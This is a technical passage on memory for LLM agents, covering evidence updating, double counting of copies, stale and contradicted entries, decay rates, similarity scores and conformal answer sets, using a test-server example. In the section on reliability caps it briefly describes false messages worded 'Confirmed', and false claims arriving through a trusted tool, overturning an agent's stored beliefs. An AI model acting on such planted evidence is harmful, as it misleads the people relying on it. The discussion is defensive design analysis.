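Instead of "prob", a sound update requires estimates of how likely this message would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for testing whether models change their beliefs rationally, includes prompts for both. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also has a model estimate likelihoods, but hides the current probability from it so that the existing belief does not influence its judgement of the new evidence.

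The software then groups the entries by source and updates the odds once per group. Suppose there was an even chance of a move on 1 June before anybody spoke, and the rumour is 7/3 times as likely if that date is right as if it is wrong. The rumour raises the odds to 7/3, a probability of 0.70. The agent's plan and summary have the same source, so they don't change the probability. Multiplying by 7/3 for each of the three entries would give 0.93. If operations then announces 8 June, and such an announcement is 19 times as likely when 1 June is wrong as when it is right, the probability falls to 0.11. If the rumour is then repeated, the probability stays at 0.11, whereas BeliefMem raises it to 0.78.

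Counting once is exactly right for copies. But if the colleague checks the operations calendar again and repeats the date, the second report is partly new evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count. In their test problems, two sources each send three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. Dependence is the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. The last column below follows from their figures, assuming the claim starts at 50%.

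| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the second and third reports. A simple approximation counts *m* reports with correlation ρ as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. For three reports it gives 1.88 at ρ = 0.3 and 1.36 at ρ = 0.6, both slightly too high. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes a method by Wu that applies this discount to sources with a common origin. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* instead raises every likelihood to a power below one, which weakens all the evidence without identifying the copies. The power was chosen on the same sample used to evaluate it.

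Shao and colleagues also tested whether language models make this adjustment themselves when the prompt includes how reliable and how dependent the reports are. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the exact probability in almost all of the 2,976 problems. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three agreeing copies as 2.9 reports, and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the starting probability.

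A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source once. The researchers measured how this changed the squared error relative to the exact answer. The instruction reduced Haiku's error by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but when they were independent it increased Haiku's error by 0.030 and that of the two strongest models by 0.044, about a third of the error that even a perfect reasoner would have. Part of this increase came from using only the earliest report from each source. Taking the majority of each source's reports would increase the error less than half as much. A softer note explaining that copies add nothing but separate reports may add something did almost no harm, though it helped Haiku much less with copies. The instruction is therefore best for weaker models and for stores full of repeated material.

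An agent's memory does not record how much its entries depend on one another, and their wording can hide a common source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes tests in which models judged claims about invented people. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of claims supported by three identical reports and all claims supported by three differently worded reports. Extraction and summarising produce such rewordings of a single message, so a filter for identical text will not catch them. A note that the reports had the same source affected Gemini's judgments but made no significant difference to those of two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2. Even recognising the common source may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that give too much credit to several publications from the same clinical trial.

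It is therefore safer for software to group the entries, using the link from each entry to its original message. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) requires that adding an exact duplicate leave the total evidence unchanged, which developers can test. BeliefMem's noisy-OR would fail this test. Grouping can also introduce errors. According to *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), mistaking a relayed report for a new observation counts evidence twice, while the opposite mistake discards evidence. If the link is missing, the developer can calculate the probability with the entry treated first as a relayed report and then as a new observation, and see whether the decision changes.

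### Probabilities of being useful

A memory can also store the probability that an entry will help with a task, which is different from the probability that the entry is true. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, BEAM. Its entries are lessons from earlier tasks, such as when to use a certain method of calculation.

BEAM represents a lesson's usefulness by a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates. The curve has two parameters, α for favourable evidence and β for unfavourable, and its mean is α/(α + β). If both start at 1 and each result adds 1 to the matching parameter, a lesson that worked in its only attempt has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. A lesson that worked 97 times in 100 has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100% compared with 97%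 for the second.

BEAM uses a small language model to predict α and β from the current task and a lesson, rather than keeping such counts. This lets the system rate lessons it has never used, and rate the same lesson differently for different tasks. It then draws a random success rate from each lesson's curve and combines it with text similarity to choose up to three lessons. Because of the random draw, called Thompson sampling, the system sometimes tries lessons whose value is uncertain.

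After the task, BEAM measures each lesson's contribution by repeating the task without that lesson. Suppose the agent succeeds with three lessons and fails only when the first is missing. The first lesson gets +1 and the others get 0. A lesson whose removal turns failure into success gets −1. BEAM combines this contribution with the overall results into a target between 0 and 1, and trains the small model to predict it. So the "Bayesian" update in the paper's title is a training step for the small model, and BEAM does not use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each lesson.

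Xu and colleagues tested BEAM on five benchmarks of reasoning and programming:

| Model solving the tasks | No memory | Best other memory system | BEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.2% | 49.5% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 52.1% | 54.6% |

These are averages over the five. Choosing lessons by similarity alone lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks where the researchers tried it. BEAM also generates three answers to each task and has a judge model choose one, which could account for part of the gain. Three of the other memory systems still did worse than BEAM on the two benchmarks tested when they had the same number of attempts and the same judge. The result is reasonable evidence for rating lessons by what they contribute, but the method needs quick feedback on every task and several extra runs to divide credit among the lessons.

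A usefulness rating could mislead in the test server example, because an entry with the date "1 June" may help the agent produce a tidy plan many times before anybody discovers that the date is wrong. The agent can use the rating to choose which entries to retrieve, but the rating should not replace the probability that a claim is true.

### When a number is worth storing

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested the value of Bayesian updating separately from the rest of a memory system. The system, Nous, keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of each attribute. On 385 LoCoMo questions, replacing Bayes' rule with a rule that keeps the latest value lowered F1 only from 36.8 to 36.3, and a model judge rated the simpler version slightly higher. Most of these questions concern facts that somebody states once or that change without dispute. The result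 makes it doubtful that BeliefMem's lead on LoCoMo comes from its probabilities.

The updates in Nous also gave every observation the same reliability. Singh then had the extraction model estimate reliability from the wording, so that a confident statement got about 0.95 and a hedged one about 0.23. On 48 invented scenarios in which statements contradicted one another or facts changed, Nous found the current value every time. Keeping the latest value worked in 67% of the scenarios, and a language model that read all the statements was right in 90%, only five scenarios fewer than Nous. Singh had also written the scenarios so that confident statements were usually true. In 12 further scenarios where the confident statements were false and the hedged ones true, Nous got none right.

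In Nous, a hedged remark with low reliability can count as evidence against the date it mentions. With two possible dates, recording "probably 1 June" with a reliability of 0.23 lowers the probability of 1 June from 0.50 to 0.23. A hedged remark is usually weak support, with a likelihood ratio slightly above one, and a worthless remark should have a ratio of exactly one.

Wording is also easy to fake. A false message beginning "Confirmed" got a reliability of 0.96. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh a claim differently depending on its stated source, even when nothing verifies that source. Singh's remedy is to cap the reliability of each channel, for example at 0.2 for web pages, and let the wording only lower it. With these caps, fifty false messages could not overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. But the attack still succeeded every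 time when the false claim arrived through a trusted tool and the system lost track of its origin. The caps also blocked true corrections from low-trust channels, which reduced accuracy from 100% to 54% in one test.

Storing probabilities is therefore worth the effort when observations about the same question keep arriving, differ in reliability and have error rates that somebody can measure. The tool that times out is a good example. Its logs record how often calls fail while the service is running, every new call adds evidence, and the agent must repeatedly decide whether to try again. An agent can store the counts and calculate the probability when needed, without asking a language model for a number.

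The rumour about the server is a single remark from a person with no track record. The note "Unnamed person, rumour, 12 May" is enough to make the agent ask operations, and adding a probability of 0.70 would only make the note look more exact. If another message gives 8 June, the agent can store both dates with their sources and leave out the probabilities. BeliefMem's ALFWorld results suggest that storing the alternatives this way brings much of the benefit, and it avoids most of the extra calculation.

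## Handling memories that are old or contradicted

Suppose an agent has stored 1 June as the date of the test server's move, and a new message gives the date as 8 June. Three situations can produce these two dates, and each calls for different treatment of the old entry.

| Situation | Example | What to do with the old entry |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was always wrong | The colleague had confused the test server with the staging server | Delete it, or withdraw it from use and keep a copy for audit |
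| The claim was true and has changed | Operations postponed the move on 20 May | Close its period of validity: "planned date 1 June, until 20 May" |
| Two sources disagree now | The migration plan gives 1 June and the team calendar gives 8 June | Keep both, with their sources, until somebody settles the matter |

Confusing these situations causes errors. If the agent deletes a date that was once correct, it can't explain later why it booked tests for 2 June. If it gives an end date to a claim that was never true, its memory still records the claim as true in the past. If it treats a disagreement as a change, it accepts whichever message came last. The wording of a message often shows which situation applies ("postponed" for a change, "I mixed them up" for a mistake). When it doesn't, keeping both dates is the safest default because no information is lost.

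Mullick and Tüzün use separate labels for superseded, retracted and expired entries. An entry expires when its event date passes, but no message marks the change, so the entry may still be labelled "active". They also note that whether an old value is useful depends on the question. Answering "When does the server move?" requires only the current date, while answering "How did the date change?" requires both the old and current dates. When an entry changes, *PACMI* (2026), a method for managing stale entries, also re-evaluates the entries that depend on it, which here would include the plan for 2 June.

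### Changes that never reach the memory

All of these treatments need some sign that the claim is wrong. Kwon measured what happens without one, using the sessions where Alice was once an administrator but now has a lower clearance. Mem0 and LangMem each processed four sessions per condition, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided four access requests per session. When the session included the correction, the agent wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened outside the session, it wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0's entries and 75% with LangMem's.

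Each condition had 16 requests, and the products differed by one request. Kwon also wrote the sessions, so the rates don't show how often this happens in practice. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the rates, because the agent had only the old entry to go on. In a related test, Kwon gave the agent a staff directory with Alice's true clearance alongside the false memory. Three models then decided every request correctly, without passing any on. Kwon designed the directory to be always right, but a real one may contain errors.

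### Updates that the agent receives and loses

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested agents that did receive the update. Each agent read a conversation one session at a time and kept notes of at most 300 characters, which it rewrote after every session. It then answered from the notes alone. The 78 questions, from LongMemEval, asked for the current value of something that had changed.

| Model | Whole conversation in the input | Notes only |
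|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Longer histories made the problem worse. On 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% with about two sessions to 28% with about 48 sessions. Raising the limit on the notes in proportion to the history, to about 7,150 characters, left accuracy at 28%, although a test this small could miss a moderate benefit.

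Patel describes these results as a failure to update, but some of the errors look like ordinary forgetting. Asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her. Every question concerned a changed fact, so the test can't separate forgetting from failing to update. The difference matters in use because an agent that has forgotten a server's address will probably ask for it, while one that has kept the old address will connect to the wrong machine. Patel also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a reward for giving current values. In a single training run, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13 out of 78.

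People often don't say when something has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark only implies that an earlier one no longer holds. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Each scenario comes with a direct question (does the user still cycle to work?), a request that rests on a false assumption (plan the maintenance for the user's daily rides), and an everyday request (suggest a commute for this week).

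The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those with a false assumption. The memory products Mem0 and Zep scored 8.3% and 6.0%. Both ran on GPT-4o mini, a much older model that scored 8.7% without any memory product, so their scores probably reflect the model as much as the products.

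The search in LightMem, another memory system, returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions, but ranked the old evidence first for 88.2%. When the new remark arrived, LightMem found the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases and could have updated it then, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision explicitly. For every old entry that a new message might affect, a model keeps the entry, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current value as unknown. The last option suits the broken leg example, because the injury rules out cycling but doesn't show how the user now gets to work. With GPT-4o mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% on its designers' own benchmark. Its largest gain over GPT-4o mini alone was on questions with false assumptions, and it gained almost as much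 on direct questions. On everyday requests it scored 32% and 43% for the two types of conflict, well below Gemini's 71% and 55%.

### Old and new entries side by side

If a developer leaves both an old entry and its replacement in the store, the reader model may answer with the old one, even when told to prefer the newer. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 74 questions, each with four numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the old fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 wrong answers gave the old value.

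The test probably exaggerates the problem. Its old facts often matched common knowledge and its new ones were invented, so a model might answer that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* from its training rather than from the old entry. Both models are also small. Training would not favor an old server address over a new one in the same way. The result is still a good reason to keep replaced entries out of ordinary searches.

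The simplest way to handle a contradicted memory is to overwrite the old value of an attribute with the new one. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a more cautious rule. In the main simulation, an agent chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tool worked. At some point, the right tool changes without notice. The table shows success rates after that change, except for the last column, which shows accuracy on a separate test where the new facts are stated outright.

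| Memory | Tool changes without notice | New facts stated outright |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | – |
| Append-only (keeps every entry in use) | 0.210 | 0.583 |
| Newest entry wins | 0.210 | 0.890 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.890 |

So a memory full of old entries can be worse than none. According to the paper, memory does harm when ξη > *b*, where ξ is the chance that the search returns the old value, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* is the benefit of everything else the search returns. With ξ = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the other entries must raise the success rate by more than 40 percentage points for memory to help.

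The 0.210 for "newest entry wins" is weaker evidence against the rule than it appears. In this simulation the rule recorded only successes, so the old tool remained the newest entry until the agent happened to succeed with another. The simulation also used fixed programs instead of language models to make the choices. In the last column, where DeepSeek V4 Flash answered questions about stated facts, overwriting did as well as TEPA.

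TEPA counts the observations that support an entry (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*). Once there are at least five observations, it retires the entry if (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) falls below 0.3. An entry with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to be retired this way, so a faster rule also retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 0.34, which can happen after two failures in three attempts. Retired entries go to an archive, and the agent can restore one if the old tool starts working again.

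This suits information that an agent tests by using it, such as tools and addresses. It requires software to recognise that two entries concern the same attribute, and it doesn't help much with questions that combine several facts, where accuracy fell to 0.040. An agent can also avoid being harmed by its memory without benefiting from it. In a simulation of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new entries before relying on them succeeded 91% of the time, no better than an agent without memory.

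Overwriting has a different weakness, which BeliefMem's rule for contradictions shares. If someone repeats the 1 June rumour later, it takes precedence over the date from operations. Software should at least compare when the claims held, rather than when it stored them, and should not let hearsay replace a confirmed date.

### Validity dates

A temporal graph can keep an old value without presenting it as current. According to *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Zep gives each fact a period of validity, and a new fact can end the period of one that it contradicts. The store can then return both the test server's current location and its location in April.

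Someone or something still has to enter the end date when a fact changes. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of how memory designs compare over time, cites accuracies of 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep on questions about updated facts, so having a field for the end date is clearly not enough. The study's own test compared dated versions of each fact with a history written in prose. The model gave 72 correct answers out of 81 with the dated versions and 79 with the prose, because the dated format also showed it the outdated values. A search should therefore leave out entries that have an end date unless the question is about the past or a change.

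### A birthday and a server address

Many systems reduce an entry's weight as it ages. Suppose an agent stored a colleague's birthday and the test server's address 360 days ago. The birthday can't change. For the address, assume that half of such addresses change within 180 days, so that a quarter are still right after 360. The earlier half-life formula then gives these figures if the store uses one rate for everything:

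| Entry | Chance that it is still true | Half-life of 180 days for all | Half-life of 10 years for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Server address | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

If an agent's confidence in its memories fades at a rate that suits a person's address, it will come to doubt their birthday, which never changes. A rate slow enough for the birthday will leave the agent too sure of an old address, and any rate in between is wrong for both. The benchmark in *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) has a similar spread, with stable facts that last 90 to 3,650 days and transient ones that last 1 to 10 days.

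Separate decay rates help only if they match how quickly each kind of fact changes. *FadeMem* (2026) slows decay for important memories, but a server address is both important and likely to change. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) sets a rate for each category, with half-lives of 4 days for logistics and 19 days for facts about a person's identity. After six months, an identity fact keeps 0.2% of its weight, too little for a fact needed once a year. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) exempts core facts about the user from decay, but measures age in turns of conversation. If nobody talks to the agent for a month, the server address doesn't age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) learns how long values last from the speed and size of past changes. In its synthetic medical data, how long values lasted varied about tenfold between settings, even for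 the same kind of measurement.

Even a well-chosen rate usually affects only how high an entry ranks in a search, as in BeliefMem and in *Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory framework that runs in a web browser. Suppose the old address has a similarity of 0.90 to the question and an age weight of 0.25, for a score of 0.225. If the next best entry is a fresh note about lunch with a similarity of 0.10, the old address still comes first. The reader model then receives "The test server is at 10.0.4.12", worded as it was a year ago and without the age weight, so the lower score doesn't make the model any less confident in the address. To change that, the software has to include the entry's date and uncertainty in the text that the model receives.

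### What happens when the agent reads an entry again

In neuroscience, reconsolidation is the process by which a recalled memory becomes open to change before it settles again. Song and colleagues borrow the term for their system, REALM. After each question, a model reviews the entries that the search returned and adds, strengthens or weakens links between them, but it doesn't change their content. Strengthening a link moves its weight *w* towards 1 by *c*(1 − *w*), where *c* is the model's confidence in the change. With a confidence of 0.8, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.9.

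This step raised accuracy by about 2 points on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. Accuracy on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts rose from 84.7% to 88.9%, which fits a gain of three questions out of 72. Each LongMemEval history comes with only one question, so the researchers first had the system answer one to six practice questions generated from the sessions containing the evidence. That probably made the links more useful than they would normally be.

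None of this checks whether an entry is still true. REALM has separate link types for "contradicts" and "supersedes", and a search can skip contradicting entries. But frequent use mainly makes an entry easier to find. The two-tier memory in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement* has a stronger version of this effect, because every retrieval slows an entry's decay. An entry leaves the working memory after 46 turns if the agent never reads it, and after 206 turns if the agent has read it ten times. An agent that looks up the test server's address every day would therefore keep that address longest, even after it is out of date.

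### Rechecking at the source

Looking up the current record is the only policy that catches a change nobody reported to the agent. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied whether agents look up the right records. Each agent inherited six memories and could check the sources of two before making a business decision. One memory was a warning against repeating a discount, but a later record had withdrawn the warning.

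Six models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the source of an outdated warning in only about one case in five. They followed the warning in 77% of decisions in the main run and 75% in a repeat. In all 69 cases where an agent's own checks turned up the current record, the agent followed it. When the experimenter used one of the two checks on the warning, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

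Displaying the date of the latest source record beside each memory made little difference to what the agents checked. The rule "prefer memories that state a limit on a candidate direction" worked much better, raising correct decisions by 89 points in a store where the outdated warning ruled out the most tempting action. However, a rule chosen for restrictions won't necessarily find an outdated address, and the archive in these tests always returned the newer record along with the old one. For the test server, always looking up the date with operations before booking would be more reliable.

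| Policy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newest entry wins | Clear updates from one reliable source | A late repeat of a rumour replaces the correction |
| Decay by age | Keeping a search index small | True facts fade, and outdated ones keep their confident wording |
| Validity dates | Questions about the past | Nobody closes the period, or old values return to view |
| Retiring contradicted entries | Tools and settings that the agent uses often | Nothing happens until a contradiction arrives |
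| Rechecking at the source | Costly decisions | It takes time, and agents choose the wrong entries to check |

These policies work well together. An agent can close the entry for the old date when operations announces a new one, exclude closed entries from its searches, and still check the date before booking anything.

### Counting the old answers

A developer can test any of these policies by changing facts. In a test from *TASK Memory* (2026), the system stored 100 facts, then received new values for 50 of them. With ordinary keyword retrieval, Qwen3-8B gave the old value for 53% of the revised facts. In versions of the paper's system that automatically linked each old entry to its replacement, the figure was 5% to 10%.

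A system that gives no old answers can still be wrong often. One version with Llama-3.1-8B never gave an old value after linking, but it got only 59% of the revised facts and 45% of the unchanged ones right. The developer should therefore count current, old and other answers separately, include facts that never changed, and ask the same questions with an empty memory. Logging which entries the search returned also helps. If the new value was among them and the answer was still wrong, the error occurred in reading the entries rather than in the search.

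Using invented values, such as made-up hostnames, keeps the model's general knowledge from affecting the result. No value should contain another, because Poikarayil and colleagues found that their scoring program accepted the outdated "rugby union" as a match for "rugby". The test should include all three of the question types from Chao and colleagues, since a system that answers the direct questions correctly may still accept a false assumption. Testing about 100 revised facts gives a rough estimate, as ten outdated answers out of 100 would mean a true rate between about 6% and 17%.

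Some of the changes should appear only in the source, as with Alice's clearance. The agent can't know the new value from its memory, so it should look it up or ask. If it gives the old value without doing either, that counts as a failure, even though the store worked correctly.

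## Retrieving evidence and judging whether it is enough

On 28 May, the agent searches its memory for "When does the test server move?" The search returns five entries with a similarity score for each, and the agent has to decide whether they are enough evidence to book a deployment. A high score only shows that an entry resembles the question, so the agent can't decide from the scores alone.

### What a similarity score measures

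The score is usually the cosine similarity between the question's vector and the entry's, which compares their directions:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

Here q · e is the sum of the products of matching components, and |q| and |e| are the lengths of the vectors. For q = (1, 2, 2) and e = (2, 1, 2), the similarity is 8/(3 × 3) ≈ 0.89. The maximum is 1, when the two vectors point the same way. Real vectors have hundreds of components.

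"The test server moves on 1 June" and "The test server moves on 8 June" would both score highly against a question about when the server moves, though at most one is true. "We talked about when the test server moves" would probably score highly too, but it contains no date.

The similarity score can also be a poor guide to meaning. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, compared security alerts that shared a template. Alerts about different incidents scored up to 0.94, while rewordings of the same incident had a median score of 0.58. They used a small, fast embedding model, and a larger one might do better. In another of their tests, with a different embedding model, notes about different facts always scored below 0.5. So a developer has to choose a cut-off, such as 0.7, separately for each embedding model and type of text.

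Some systems turn the scores into weights that look like probabilities. REPLUG, one of the RAG methods that *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested, gives passage *i* with similarity sᵢ the weight exp(sᵢ)/Σ exp(sⱼ), summing over all retrieved passages. Similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give weights of 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22. Similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.3 give the same weights, because subtracting 0.6 from every score cancels out in the formula. The weights show which passage matches best, but they add up to one even if none of the passages is useful.

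A developer can calibrate the scores by labelling a few hundred question-entry pairs as relevant or irrelevant, then recording the share that were relevant at each score. This gives the probability that an entry concerns the right server, which was 0.97 in the earlier calculation. The probability that the entry is true still depends on its source, how it was extracted and its age.

### Missing entries and entries the search missed

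If none of the five entries gives a date, the agent can't tell from the results whether the date is missing from the store or the search failed to find it. A missing date calls for a message to operations, and an unfound one calls for another query. Mullick and Tüzün studied what a store must disclose for a model to judge its contents before retrieving anything. They propose a short summary with the number of entries in each state (active, superseded, retracted or expired) and the names of the attributes that the entries describe, without their values. For the test server, it would separate three situations:

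| What the store holds | Attribute name listed | Retracted entries |
|---|---|---|
| A planned move | test_server_move | 0 |
| A cancelled move | test_server_move | 1 |
| Nothing about a move | none | 0 |

A count of withdrawn entries shows that somebody withdrew an entry, but not which one, so the store should also list the names of attributes with superseded, retracted or expired entries. If a search finds nothing for an attribute on that list, the agent should search again.

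To test this, Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of a store that differed only in the relevant attribute, so the wording of the question could not reveal the answer. A reader of the summary had to judge whether the store held an outdated or withdrawn entry on the subject. They scored the judgments by AUROC, the probability that a reader rates a case with such an entry higher than a case without one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

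| Reader of the summary | Only superseded attributes named | All outdated and withdrawn attributes named |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity lookup over the names, no language model | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Naming more attributes improved results more than replacing the simple lookup with Opus did. But when the researchers padded the list of superseded attributes to 60 names, the lookup's score on questions about superseded facts fell from 0.92 to 0.74. Two of the five language models tested, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, lost only 0.06 to 0.07 and did better than the lookup. The other three, Opus, Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini, did no better than the lookup.

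Judging whether the store covers a subject at all also depends on the names. GPT-4.1 mini's score on this judgment dropped by 0.10 when the summary contained only what Mem0 can represent, and by 0.11 when it contained only what A-MEM can. With the names restored, the scores reached 0.88 and 0.90, respectively.

Current stores are far from providing this reliably. FR-Bank, the researchers' own system, marked 5,968 of 18,936 entries as stale when only about 102 should have been. Graphiti had never extracted 11 of 34 outdated or withdrawn records that its format could have represented. Information that was supplied but never extracted is only in the original messages, so an agent that finds no matching name should search the raw log, if there is one, before it asks anybody.

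All the stores in these tests were synthetic. The researchers also scored only the judgments, so the results don't show whether agents with such a summary give better answers.

### Copies that fill the search results

A search usually returns a fixed number of entries, so several notes about one fact can push out notes about other facts. Khan and Lipizzi observed this in a conversation about planning a trip. The user stated five lasting requirements, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them all. The agent saw only the last four messages but could save notes and search them. Four models from the GPT-5 family each did the task five times.

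Without notes, the agents recalled none of the requirements in any run. With notes, the store kept everything they wrote, but the agents couldn't see their earlier notes and often saved the same requirement again in different words, up to four times. Each agent then searched once and received at most eight notes. In every run, two to five of the notes received were copies, and all 18 missed requirements came from runs with more than ten notes in the store.

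The researchers then added a check before each save. The software found the most similar existing note and skipped the new one if the similarity was at least 0.70. They had set this threshold using logs from the earlier runs.

| Model | Requirements recalled, no check | Requirements recalled, with check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4.8 of 5 | 4.8 of 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.6 of 5 | 5.0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 of 5 | 4.8 of 5 |
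| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 of 5 | 5.0 of 5 |

The check blocked 109 copies and no new facts. It still missed some copies, because "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian" scored below the threshold. An agent without a store also recalled everything when the prompt told it to restate all the requirements in every reply. Restating is simpler for a short conversation with five facts, but in a 25-turn version, the store with the check cost less on all four models.

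In a memory of uncertain claims, this check could discard valuable evidence. If the store holds the rumour about 1 June and operations then confirms the date, the check may treat the confirmation as a copy. It may do the same with a correction, such as "The test server moves on 8 June". The trip test couldn't reveal such losses because its facts never changed and had only one source. It is safer to keep every entry, group those that make the same claim, and show the reader model one entry per group with all its sources. This frees places in the search results without deleting a correction.

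### Answer sets with a coverage guarantee

A system can also express doubt by returning several possible answers. Conformal prediction uses past questions to determine how many to return. The software scores how poorly the system rated the correct answer to each of *N* past questions. To allow an error rate α, it sorts these scores from best to worst and uses the one in position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉ as a threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose score is no worse than the threshold. If the new question comes from the same distribution as the old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the past scores. The set therefore contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

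Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, applied this to RAG, where either the retrieval or the answer can be wrong. Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of 10%, allots 4% to retrieval and 6% to answering, and has 300 past questions with known answers and passages. The method then works as follows:

1. For each past question, score the known best passage by its similarity to the question. The threshold is in position ⌈0.96 × 301⌉ = 289, so 11 of the 300 passages may score worse.
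2. For each past question, give the model the best passage and sample 30 answers. Group the answers by meaning and find the share in the correct group. The threshold is in position ⌈0.94 × 301⌉ = 283, so 17 correct answers may have a lower share.
3. For a new question, keep every passage that meets the retrieval threshold.
4. For each of these passages, sample 30 answers and keep every group that meets the answer threshold.
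5. Merge the groups from all the passages into one set.

Suppose the agent's question brings up two passages and the answer threshold is 20%, or six answers out of 30:

| Passage | "1 June" | "8 June" | "15 June" | Dates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration plan | 21 | 7 | 2 | 1 June, 8 June |
| Chat message | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 June |

The final set of answers is 1 June and 8 June. Retrieval misses the best passage for at most 4% of questions, and the answers from that passage omit the correct one for at most 6%, so the final set omits the correct answer for at most 10%. This limit holds even when the two errors tend to occur together. If they were independent, the limit would be slightly lower, 1 − 0.96 × 0.94 ≈ 9.8%.

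The guarantee held on average in tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but high coverage required long lists. These are the average numbers of different answers per question with GPT-3.5:

| Dataset | 50% coverage | 80% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| SQuAD | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

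Li and colleagues also searched for the split of the error budget that gave the smallest sets. The search made the sets 16% smaller on average at 80% and 90% coverage. A set of nine dates is still little help to an agent that has to book one, but it is a clear sign that the agent should ask.

The guarantee can fail if the best passage is not among the 20 that the system retrieves, or if the model never produces the correct answer in 30 attempts. The researchers tested only questions where neither happened. If either happened for 20% of an agent's questions, and the set never included the correct answer in those cases, 90% coverage of the rest would mean 72% coverage overall. The researchers suggest adding "I do not know" to the set when the model can't answer.

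New questions may also differ from the old ones. An agent's store grows every day and its users move on to new projects, so 300 questions from March may not represent those asked in June. The 90% is an average over questions. Coverage could be 95% for confirmed facts and 60% for rumours, and a set containing a single date isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right.

The coverage also depends on how software compares answers. In the tests, an answer counted as correct if its word-overlap score with the reference was above 0.3. By that rule, "8 June" would match "1 June", because the two dates share one of their two words. A developer should compare dates by value instead.

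### Predicting whether a passage will help

TRAQ needs many answers for each question. With about 15 passages, which Li and colleagues describe as typical, 30 answers per passage come to 450. A cheaper method is to train a small model to predict whether each passage will help the reader model answer correctly. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, define a passage's utility as

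v = (a + e)/2

To measure it, they have the reader model answer the question from that passage alone. The value *a* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and *e* is a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the passage supports the answer. With invented values of *e*, the possible cases look like this:

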